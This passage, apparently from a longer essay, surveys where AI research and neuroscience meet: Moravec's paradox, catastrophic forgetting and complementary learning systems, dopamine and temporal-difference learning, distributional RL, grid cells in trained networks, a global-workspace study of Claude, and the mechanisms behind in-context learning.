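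His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so natural selection has had little time to improve it. People find perception easy because evolution has given them excellent machinery for it, which they cannot observe at work.

Moravec later estimated how much computation the retina does. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A vision program of the time needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second. The computers that researchers used in the 1970s managed about a million. If this is roughly right, their programs ran a thousand times too slowly to match even the retina. People had mainly overlooked the amount of computation that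 vision requires, rather than a principle nobody had imagined.

The idea that seeing involves hidden work also predates computers. In the 1860s the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that perception depends on unconscious inferences from what reaches the senses. Trying to build machines that could see showed how much had to be inferred, and that reasonable guesses about how to do it did not work very well.

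Some results from 2025 still fit Moravec's observation. In July, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In April, the company Physical Intelligence had described π0.5, a system that controlled robots as they tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never entered. The result was impressive partly because putting dishes in a sink in an unfamiliar house was hard for a robot. The company reported that the system still made mistakes in planning and movement.

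Other results fit Moravec's observation badly. In 2022 a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich climbed a Swiss hill in 31 minutes, slightly less than the time suggested for human hikers. Networks became good at recognising objects years before any could do advanced mathematics. Language models now also do well at working out what "it" refers to in a sentence, which people find easy. Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble with simple games came from the harness, so it supports Moravec less than it first appears to.

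How much practice a machine can get at an ability seems to explain these differences better than how old the ability is. Developers can train models on enormous amounts of text, and a simulated robot can fall over millions of times without damage. No comparable record exists of what hands feel when they pick up wet plates or fold a shirt, and such contact is hard to simulate accurately. If this explanation is right, more data of the right kind should make robots better at housework without any new principle.

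### Why networks forgot how to add

People usually learn one thing after another, but researchers in the 1980s normally trained a neural network on all its examples together, going through the whole set repeatedly. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested what would happen if a network had to learn in sequence, as people do. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the result.

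They first trained a network on 17 sums that involve adding 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it only on the 17 sums that involve adding 2. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums had fallen from 100 per cent to 20. After five more it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. (The sums 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 belong to both sets, so this count presumably leaves them out.)

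New learning disturbs old memories in people too, but less abruptly. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs of words such as "dax" and "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same nonsense syllables. They forgot the original pairs gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it again forgot almost at once. Researchers call this sudden loss *catastrophic forgetting* or *catastrophic interference*.

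It happens because a network uses the same connections for everything it learns. Consider a network with two inputs and two connections, of strengths *a* and *b*:

output = *a* × (first input) + *b* × (second input)

With both strengths at 1, the network correctly gives 2 for the inputs (1, 1). Suppose someone then trains it only to give 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Since the second input is zero, training changes only *a*, which rises to 3. The network now gives 4 for the old example instead of 2. Training that alternated between the two examples would have reached strengths of 3 and −1, which are right for both.

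McCloskey and Cohen wrote that researchers already knew new learning could damage old learning in a network, but often described the damage as mild or easy to avoid. The mathematician Stephen Grossberg had also discussed the general difficulty, known as the stability–plasticity problem, of how a memory can take in new information without losing what it already holds. The addition experiment showed how badly an ordinary network could fail at this.

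Part of the failure is specific to one design. Networks in which each item activates only a few units forget less, because different items share fewer connections, but they also tend to generalise worse to new examples. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes another remedy, in which Hetherington first trained a network on many items of the same kind as those it would learn later. According to French, this can eliminate the problem when the items have a lot of structure in common, since a new item then resembles what the network has already learned. Researchers also found that a network that seems to have forgotten everything can sometimes relearn it very quickly, so some of the old learning had remained.

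Networks generalise because they use the same connections for many examples, but this also makes them forget, since learning something new changes connections that hold old knowledge. A list of facts avoids this problem because adding an entry leaves the others intact, but a list cannot generalise. Any memory that learns general patterns from experience is therefore likely to face a conflict between keeping old knowledge and learning new things, even if it can avoid sudden and complete forgetting. Developers still face this conflict when they train language models further, and a later section considers whether such models can learn continually.

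### Do animals always avoid it?

A requirement can go unnoticed until machines fail at it only if natural minds meet it, and they seem to keep old learning while acquiring new learning only most of the time. French reports experiments in which rats learned to press a lever when they expected food. The food came after 40 seconds at first, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. The rats took as long to adjust to the second change as to the first, as if they had kept nothing from their original training. Rats that had learned both delays together could later switch between them quickly. A simple neural network would behave in much the same way, although slow relearning is only indirect evidence that the original memory had gone.

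Something similar can happen to people. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports that people learning movements showed signs of catastrophic interference under some conditions but not others. In a related experiment published in 1996, people learned to move a robotic handle against one pattern of forces and then against another. Those who learned the second straight away lost the first skill, but those who waited four hours kept it. This suggests that a new skill needs time to become secure. Later researchers found interference even after much longer delays, so the four-hour result is uncertain.

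### A fast memory that teaches a slow one

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that mammals have two kinds of memory partly because a single network would forget in this way. In their theory, called *complementary learning systems*, the neocortex (most of the brain's outer layer) changes its connections gradually as it learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus, a smaller structure deep inside each side of the brain, quickly stores individual experiences as patterns of activity that overlap very little. It then replays them, especially during rest and sleep, so the neocortex learns from new experiences mixed with old ones.

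They demonstrated the advantage with a network that had learned facts about plants and animals. When they repeatedly trained it only on new facts about penguins, which are birds that swim but cannot fly, it learned quickly but began to make mistakes about other animals. When they mixed the penguin facts with the earlier examples, it learned more slowly but kept nearly everything it knew.

The neocortex has to learn slowly for another reason. Suppose a system estimates how often something happens by moving its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation. If the fraction is one half, the latest observation counts for half of the estimate, so one unusual observation can ruin it. If the fraction is one hundredth, the estimate reflects hundreds of observations, but the system can hardly remember the latest one. No single fraction is good for both estimating frequencies and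 remembering recent events.

The idea of two memory stores is older than the discovery of catastrophic forgetting in neural networks. In 1971 Marr proposed that the hippocampus holds memories temporarily and later passes them to the neocortex. Doctors had also known since the 1950s that damage to the hippocampus can prevent people from forming new memories while leaving many old ones intact. Catastrophic forgetting added a reason for the arrangement by showing what would go wrong if a slow learner of this kind had to absorb each new experience immediately.

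Evidence from patients supports the division of labour. To treat the epilepsy of Henry Molaison, known for decades as H.M., a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. He could still improve at skills such as tracing a shape in a mirror, but he could hardly remember new events. In a 1988 study, researchers tried to teach him the meanings of eight words, one of which he already knew, and hundreds of trials had little effect. Slow learning from repetition was evidently not enough to learn arbitrary new facts.

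The age of a memory also matters, as the theory predicts. Stuart Zola-Morgan and Larry Squire taught monkeys to choose between pairs of objects at different times between two and sixteen weeks before damaging the hippocampus. Afterwards, the monkeys remembered the older pairs better than the recent ones, whereas healthy monkeys remembered the recent ones better. The older memories seem to have already become established outside the hippocampus.

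There is direct evidence of replay too. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton found that cells in a rat's hippocampus that had fired together while it explored tended to fire together again when it slept. This might be a side effect of the day's activity. But in 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of hippocampal activity that contain most replay, and the rats then learned a maze more slowly than rats that had received the same stimulation at other times. This suggests that the bursts help to form memories. It does not show that their purpose is to protect old knowledge from new. One could test that by checking whether new learning erases older memories when the bursts are interrupted.

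Dorothy Tse and colleagues reported in 2007 that rats which had spent weeks learning where to find food of different flavours could learn new pairs of flavour and place in a single trial. Two days later they no longer needed the hippocampus to remember the new pairs. This forced a change in the theory, which held that the neocortex always learns slowly. In 2013 McClelland found that his network could also learn new facts quickly, with little damage to the old ones, if they fitted what it already knew. The penguin had caused trouble because it was a bird that swam like a fish, which did not fit what the network had learned.

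## Have ideas developed for machines turned out to describe brains?

The theory of complementary learning systems used a failure of neural networks to explain why mammals have two kinds of memory. Researchers have also looked in animals for methods that work well in machines. The mechanical flapper helped to explain insect flight because air follows the same physical laws around a model wing as around a real one. Brains and computers, however, may do the same job in different ways, so a method that works in a program is only a suggestion about what to look for in an animal.

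### Prediction errors and dopamine

The best-known case concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain cells deep in the brain release. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded these cells in monkeys that were learning to expect a drop of juice after a signal. At first the cells fired a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned what the signal meant, the cells fired at the signal and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice did not come, they fired less than usual at the moment it was due. This pattern was hard to explain if dopamine simply signalled pleasure.

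Computer scientists already had an equation that behaved like this. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed *temporal-difference learning*, which lets a program improve its predictions of reward at every step instead of waiting for the final outcome. The program stores a *value* for each situation, which is its estimate of the total reward still to come. Whenever it moves from one situation to the next, it calculates a prediction error:

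*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward the program has just received, *V*(*s*) is the value of the situation it has left, and *V*(*s*′) is the value of the new one. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program then adds a fraction of the error to the old value. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon network learned this way.

Suppose a drop of juice worth 1 always follows a light, and *γ* is 1. Before learning, every value is 0, so the error is 0 when the light comes on and 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 when the juice arrives. After many repetitions, the value of the light reaches 1. The light comes on unpredictably, so the value of the moment before it stays near 0. The error is now 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 at the light and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the juice. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

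In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared this equation with the recordings. The cells' activity matched it in all three situations, and they proposed that dopamine carries the prediction error to other parts of the brain, which learn from it. The match alone could not show that animals learn from the dopamine signal. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this in 2013 using an effect called blocking. A rat that already expects sugar after one cue normally learns little about a second cue presented with the first, because the sugar is not a surprise. When the researchers artificially activated dopamine cells as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue.

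Perhaps the extra dopamine only made the sugar seem better. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) discusses a newer experiment that distinguished between this explanation and prediction error, and its results supported prediction error.

Temporal-difference learning, the idea used to explain Schultz's recordings, came partly from research on animals. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn in proportion to the difference between what they expect and what they get, which explains blocking. Temporal-difference learning extends their model to cover delays between a signal and its reward. It corrects each prediction with the next one, a method Arthur Samuel had used in his draughts program in the 1950s.

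### Does the brain look forwards or backwards?

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Jeong, Taylor and colleagues suggested a different explanation, in which an animal that gets a reward searches its memory for the cause by checking whether some cue came before rewards more often than chance would predict. On this account, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn what causes it. They called this signal ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"). In simulations, their theory also reproduced the classic findings, so those findings do not show which of the two theories is right.

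They therefore ran eleven tests on mice in which the theories predicted different results. In one, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The first drops should have been the most surprising, so a prediction error should have started high and fallen slightly. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice had licked up the sugar water eagerly from the first drop, so they were not just slowly learning to like it.

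In another test, mice learned that sugar came 3 seconds after a sound, and the researchers then lengthened the wait to 9 seconds. With *γ* below 1, a longer wait should make the sound less valuable and reduce the dopamine response to it. The mice adjusted their licking to the new delay, but the dopamine response did not change significantly.

Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, which defends the prediction-error theory, replied with an experiment. Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, taught mice that a signal predicted a reward, then gave them additional rewards at other times. When the additional rewards came without warning, the mice licked less after the original signal, and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a different signal announced the additional rewards, neither the licking nor the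 dopamine response changed. An animal that learns by looking back from rewards to what preceded them should treat the two cases alike, because in both the original signal no longer comes before every reward.

Temporal-difference learning can explain the result if the model represents the time between trials suitably. This condition is a weakness, because the equation does not specify how an animal divides its experience into situations, so a theorist can often save the theory by choosing a different division. Qian and colleagues partly answered this objection by training neural networks with temporal-difference learning. The networks developed a division similar to the one the researchers had designed by hand.

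Supporters of ANCCR reply in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that the mice may have come to treat two signals for the same reward as equivalent, in which case the announced rewards would have protected the link between the original signal and the reward. They have also found that the time between rewards matters more than temporal-difference models usually allow. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, mice that had a twentieth as many rewards in the same total time learned just as much. A modeller could add a rule that makes rare rewards count for more, but the temporal-difference equation doesn't imply one.

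Uchida's group has looked for the subtraction in the brain's wiring. In untrained mice, they used light to activate cells that influence the dopamine cells, and varied the strength of the activation over time. The dopamine cells responded to changes in the activation much as the equation requires. In The Transmitter's *reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Uchida said he was not claiming that all reward learning depends on this method "or even dopamine". Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, replied that the findings do not "totally rule out" his model, which also compares the current state's value with the previous state's.

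Dopamine cells also respond to new things, threats and movement, according to Infobae's *Dopamina bajo la lupa* (2026), a news article on the dispute. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, found that bursts of dopamine both teach an animal to respond to a signal and help produce the response. The prediction error still describes a large part of what these cells do, and it explained previously puzzling recordings. But no experiment has yet forced either side in the dopamine dispute to abandon its position, whereas the flapper provided evidence against one explanation of insect lift.

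### Learning more than the average

Ordinary temporal-difference learning stores only the average total reward expected from a choice. A choice that gives 0 or 10 with equal probability gets a value of 5, the same as a choice that always gives 5. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) describes a program, C51, that learns the probability of each of 51 possible reward totals. This approach is called *distributional reinforcement learning*. C51 played many Atari video games far better than a program that learned only averages. Other researchers had tried learning whole distributions by 2010, but with less striking results.

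It was not obvious why this helped, because C51 still chose the action with the highest average. Two years later, *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) noted that there was still little theory to explain the improvement, and that nobody knew whether it extended to simpler tasks. Predicting a whole distribution may help by making a neural network learn more useful features of the game.

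Will Dabney and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested in 2020 that dopamine cells might learn distributions as well. They relied on a later version of the method, in which different predictors settle at different points in the range of possible rewards. This happens if some predictors adjust more after good surprises and others after bad ones. Suppose a prediction *V* rises by *a* times the error when a reward is better than predicted, and falls by *b* times the error when it is worse. With rewards of 0 and 10 equally likely, it settles where the two adjustments balance:

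*a*(10 − *V*) = *bV*, so *V* = 10*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, the prediction settles at 5. It settles at 7.5 if *a* is three times *b*, and at 2.5 if *b* is three times *a*. A reward of 6 should therefore increase the firing of a dopamine cell whose prediction is 2.5 and reduce the firing of one whose prediction is 7.5. If all the cells shared one prediction, they would switch from reduced to increased firing at the same reward size.

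Uchida's laboratory already had suitable recordings from mice that had received drops of seven different sizes at random. The cells switched at different sizes, and those that switched at larger sizes tended to respond more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory required. From the cells' responses alone, the researchers could roughly reconstruct the distribution of rewards the mice had received. This is better evidence than the original dopamine work that engineering can lead to a discovery about brains, because a method developed for game-playing programs gave people a reason to look for the pattern in data that already existed.

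Later studies have found related patterns in other parts of the brain. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports that individual cells in part of the monkey's frontal cortex predict different levels of reward, from low to high, and learn at different rates from good and bad surprises. In 2025 Adam Lowet and colleagues recorded cells in the mouse striatum, a region that receives dopamine, and found that their activity reflected how variable a reward was as well as its average. Damage to the dopamine supply disrupted the information about variability but not about the average.

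The pattern is better established than its interpretation. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* acknowledges that the theory does not explain all the differences between cells. Heiko Schütt, Dongjae Kim and Wei Ji Ma argued in 2024 that dopamine cells might instead differ because a population can transmit more information about rewards if its cells are sensitive to different reward sizes. The learning rule they derived closely resembles the distributional one, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. It is also unclear what the mouse gains from tracking the distribution, and the benefit is not fully understood even in programs that play Atari games.

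### Networks that developed grid cells

In 2005 Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group in Norway described *grid cells*, which lie close to the hippocampus, in rats. Each cell fires when the rat is at any of many places that form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor of a room. Many researchers think the cells help animals track their position by adding up their own movements, a skill called *path integration*.

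In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to do path integration. It received the speed and turns of a simulated rat and had to predict the activity of simulated *place cells*, which each fire in one part of a room, and of cells that indicate which way the head is facing. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed patterns like those of grid cells. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) reported a similar result from a different group. These results began to suggest that the task itself required a grid, which in Marr's terms would place the grid close to the computational theory and mean it was more than a peculiarity of rats.

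In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) found grid-like patterns even in networks unrelated to navigation. But their navigation networks produced grids only "under a proper setting of training parameters", which raised the question of how many settings would work.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete investigated this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings. Most learned path integration, but few developed grid cells. Whether grid cells appeared depended heavily on how the modellers had defined the simulated place cells. In one widely used kind of network, grids appeared when each place cell had a ring of reduced activity, of a suitable width, around its preferred spot. Real place cells generally lack such a ring, and with more realistic ones the grids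 mostly disappeared. The modellers' choice of width also determined the spacing of the grid, so the network had not learned the spacing independently.

Networks often learn path integration without grid cells, so path integration does not require them. In 2023, Vemund Schøyen and colleagues added to the doubts about the role of grid cells by removing units from a trained network. Removing the most grid-like units did little harm to the network's path integration, while removing units that fired in parallel bands did much more.

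*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories of grid cells, cites replies from both sides of this continuing argument. Some of those who built the networks argue that mathematics can predict which training goals will produce grids, so they would expect most settings to fail. Schaeffer and colleagues later trained networks without any simulated place cells and obtained grids with several different spacings, as rats have. But they chose training goals based on what theorists already thought a grid code was good for. Their success shows that training can produce grid cells if the builder knows which goals to set, but it is much weaker evidence that a builder who had never heard of grid cells would have discovered them.

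### A theory of the brain inside a language model

Researchers studying language models have gone in the opposite direction, taking a theory of the human brain and looking for the same organisation in a machine. According to *global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain contains many specialised processes that mostly work separately and unconsciously. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all of these processes can use it. People can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it. Baars had himself borrowed from artificial intelligence, in particular from speech-recognition programs of the 1970s whose components shared partial results on a common "blackboard".

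Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such a workspace in Claude, the language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They started from the observation that people can usually put conscious thoughts into words. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Every layer adds to these numbers, and the last layer turns them into a prediction. For each layer, the researchers calculated how small changes to the numbers would affect the words the model produced at that point or later. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts, which left the effects common to many contexts. This gave them a pattern of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary that generally made the model more likely to produce that token.

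They named the method the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical table of such effects, and called the combinations of a few of these patterns the *J-space*. About 25 patterns are typically active at once in the middle layers. Together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity.

Because the method guarantees that the J-space has some connection with what the model can put into words, the researchers tested whether it does anything else. The model completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the pattern for "spider" was active although the word appeared in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions that required a similar unstated step, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of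 the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They also tested whether different processes could use the same pattern. Replacing the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger set of tests, though, only 76 of 192 replacements worked, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacements. Most failures occurred where the original pattern had been weak, which may mean that the method finds only part of the workspace.

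The clearest parallel with human consciousness came from an experiment with a Spanish passage. The researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", and the model then identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It evidently had other information about the language that it could use for writing but not for answering questions. Similarly, no character count appeared in the J-space when the model broke lines at the right length, but one did appear when it had to report the length.

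Suppressing the most active patterns also impaired some abilities more than others. The model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts, but its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. It did better on arithmetic problems when it could write out the steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary written at Anthropic's invitation, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache called the finding a landmark. They helped to develop the neuronal version of the theory, which makes their opinion valuable but also gives them an interest in the theory being right. They suggested further experiments, including one comparing naming something with deliberately avoiding its name. The model read a description of croissants, the Louvre and a famous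 iron tower, and had to name either the country it suggested or a different one. Suppressing the pattern for "France" in the earlier workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it fail to avoid the name about five times as often.

Some of the resemblance comes from the design of language models. Because each layer adds to the same list of numbers, every later layer has access to everything in it, whether or not the model has learned to use a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues therefore checked whether the model processed the J-space differently from the rest of the list. In the middle layers, the next stage of processing amplified J-space patterns up to about ten times as much as random ones, a difference that the design alone cannot explain.

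The brain's workspace is also thought to work differently from the model's. Signals in the brain travel back and forth between regions, keeping a thought active, whereas a language model processes each token in a single pass through its layers. It can return to an idea only by using what it has stored or written for earlier tokens. The researchers also did not find separate specialised processes competing to put information into the model's workspace.

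In people, a faint image seems either to enter consciousness or not, with a sudden increase in brain activity if it does. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar by giving the model a mixture of two country names. The early layers represented the mixture roughly in proportion, while later layers switched sharply from one country to the other. This suggests, but does not establish, that the model's workspace has the same kind of limit as a person's. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at once, and usually one or two in any one layer.

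None of this shows that Claude has experiences. The theory concerns which information a system can report and use, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position. Dehaene and Naccache are more willing to attribute some degree of consciousness to a machine with the right organisation, but they point out that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

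Claude's workspace also did not develop independently of human thinking. Claude learned from text written by people, much of it describing their thoughts and reasoning, so it may have acquired a human-like organisation by learning to imitate them. A workspace in a system trained on something other than human language would be better evidence that flexible thinking requires one.

The finding may still be useful to neuroscientists. The original theory predicted specialised workspace neurons with long connections, but in Claude the same units carry information both inside and outside the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache now want researchers to record many cells in the frontal cortex at once to check whether this is also true of the brain.

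## Which abilities appeared in trained systems without anyone designing them?

Nobody at Anthropic designed a workspace for Claude, and nobody designed many of the other abilities that language models have. The best-studied example is *in-context learning*, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

A good language model will continue the prompt "cow: calf, dog: puppy, cat:" with "kitten" and the prompt "cow: moo, dog: woof, cat:" with "meow". Both prompts end with the same word, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. Its parameters don't change as it does this, and it carries nothing over to a new prompt.

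Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested how well GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, could pick up a task from its prompt. They gave it no examples, one example, or as many as would fit, usually between 10 and 100. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, it answered 64.3 per cent of the questions correctly with no examples, 68.0 per cent with one and 71.2 per cent with more. The last score matched or beat those of models trained specially for the quiz that, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. The examples did not contain the answers to the other questions, so they presumably showed the model what kind of answer the quiz required. GPT-3 could also use an unfamiliar word in a sentence after a single definition, though it did badly on some tests of reading comprehension.

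The same researchers trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Larger models usually gained more from examples than smaller ones did.

GPT-3's developers did not design its ability to learn a task from its prompt, but by 2020 they had reason to expect it. OpenAI had already tried giving GPT-2 tasks through its prompt, with poor results. In one test it answered only 4 per cent of the questions correctly. Brown and colleagues suspected that a much larger model would do better, and built GPT-3 partly to find out. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues had deliberately trained networks to learn new tasks without changing their connections, by giving them one small task after another. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text. Web pages are full of lists, tables and repeated phrases, so a network makes fewer errors if it uses the first part of a page to predict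 the rest.

### How a network continues a pattern

Researchers understand one mechanism for this well, at least in small models. Each layer of a transformer contains several *attention heads*, each with its own relevance scores. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Suppose a text mentions Michael Faraday, and the word "Michael" appears again later.

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to every token a record of the token before it. "Faraday" now carries the information that it came after "Michael".
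2. At the second "Michael", a head in a later layer compares the current word with these records and gives a high relevance score to the token whose record matches, which is "Faraday".
3. The later head copies "Faraday" forward, and the model becomes more likely to predict it as the next word.

Researchers at Anthropic named the later head an *induction head*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that its procedure is general and does not rely on a stored association between two particular words. It would work equally well for Michael Jordan or for a name nobody has ever had. A one-layer transformer cannot do this, because the first head has to finish its records before the second can search them.

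Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, suggested that induction heads might carry out most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They studied 34 models throughout training. Early on, every model with more than one layer suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and induction heads formed at the same point. When the researchers changed the network's design in a way that affected whether or when these heads could form, the improvement changed accordingly. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of their ability to learn in context.

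Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational, as they acknowledged, so something else that developed at the same time could have been responsible. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* describes a more direct test on somewhat larger models. With their induction heads disabled, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted made-up sequences of tokens no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but still beat chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. However, induction heads handle made-up sequences best, and few people use language models to continue such sequences.

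### What else might be at work

Literal copying doesn't help with the prompt about cats, because "kitten" does not appear in it. The model needs some way to represent the task, which is to name the young of each animal. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes attention heads that seem to carry this kind of information. Researchers average the output of these heads over many prompts for one task, such as naming a country's capital. When they add this average, called a *function vector*, to the model's activations on a prompt that contains no examples, the model still does the task. Only some of these heads also behave like induction heads.

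Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model ten examples of a task, then tested it on a new case with different heads disabled. Accuracy fell sharply without the function-vector heads and somewhat without the induction heads. Some heads do a little of both jobs, so the researchers also disabled only the induction heads that were not among the top function-vector heads. Models with more than a billion parameters then did about as well as when heads chosen at random were disabled.

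The two teams measured different things, so this need not contradict the earlier finding. Olsson and colleagues measured how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th, and by that measure induction heads did matter more in most of the larger models. Predicting ordinary text often means repeating names and phrases, whereas the tasks that Yin and Steinhardt used require the model to work out a rule. They also found that many heads start out as induction heads during training and later become function-vector heads, while none change in the other direction. They suspect that the simpler mechanism helps the network learn the more complicated one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the internal mechanisms of models, also describes induction as more complex in large models than in small ones, although it still involves finding an earlier match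 and retrieving what followed.

According to another account, the network does something like a step of training as it reads the prompt. Damai Dai and colleagues proposed this for GPT models in 2022, and Johannes von Oswald and colleagues worked out how it could happen in simple numerical tasks. Suppose the prompt gives two examples of an unknown rule, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks for the output when the input is 3. A program could assume that the output is *w* times the input, start with *w* at 0, and take one training step. If the error is half the sum of the squared differences and the step size is 0.2, then

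new *w* = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. A simplified attention head can get the same answer without calculating *w*. It gives each example a weight of 0.2 × the example's input × the new input, which comes to 0.6 and 1.2, and adds up the weighted outputs: 0.6 × 2 + 1.2 × 4 = 6. Small transformers trained on tasks like this one arrive at nearly the same method. This is weaker evidence about language models, which use a more complicated form of attention and learn from text.

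Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt or only recognised tasks it had met in training. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues gave models examples with randomly chosen labels. On many classification tasks the models did almost as well as with correct labels, so the examples must have mainly helped them identify a familiar task. A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google reversed the labels, for instance labelling positive film reviews as negative. Small models largely kept to the usual meanings, but large ones tended to follow the examples. Models therefore seem to both recognise familiar tasks and learn from the prompt, with larger models learning more.

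### Which training data produce the ability

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause in the training data. They trained small transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with numerical labels, followed by a ninth character whose label the network had to predict. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so a network could succeed by memorising the labels. But in some sequences the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the network could also find its label by looking back through the sequence. The researchers then tested the networks on new characters with arbitrary labels, which they could predict only by looking back.

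The networks got better at this when more of the training sequences contained repeats and when the data included a greater variety of characters, up to 1,600 and beyond. Changing a character's label from one sequence to the next, or showing it in several people's handwriting, also helped, which made memorising harder. Ordinary text has similar properties. A rare surname may appear ten times in one article and then not again for thousands of pages, and many words change meaning with context.

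Networks that became better at learning from context usually became worse at remembering fixed labels. They could do both when a few characters in the training data were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in natural languages. Developers train language models on this kind of data, although they chose text for other reasons.

Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary, did not acquire in-context learning from the same data. But Hochreiter's recurrent networks had learned it when he trained them for it directly. In-context learning therefore does not require attention, though attention may make it much easier to acquire without direct training.

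Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified transformer and found that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length would make it take about four times as long. They also found that, of all the ways training could change the parameters, only three combinations of changes accounted for the head's formation.

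### A familiar function from an unexpected source

People have always been able to learn a task from a few examples, and Brown and colleagues gave this as a reason for wanting machines to do it. Other animals can too. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys hundreds of puzzles, each with food under one of two unfamiliar objects. At first they needed many tries at each puzzle, but eventually they chose correctly after a single try. In-context learning is therefore an unplanned ability but not a new function. Researchers discovered that a network could acquire it by learning to predict text.

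That discovery bears on Kokotajlo's worry that AI might need decades of research to learn from as few examples as people do. A language model needs an enormous amount of text to acquire in-context learning, but afterwards it can learn many tasks from a few examples. Researchers identified the mechanism, induction heads, only after models had learned it, much as Kutta explained the lift of Lilienthal's wing after Lilienthal had flown it.

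### Do abilities appear suddenly?

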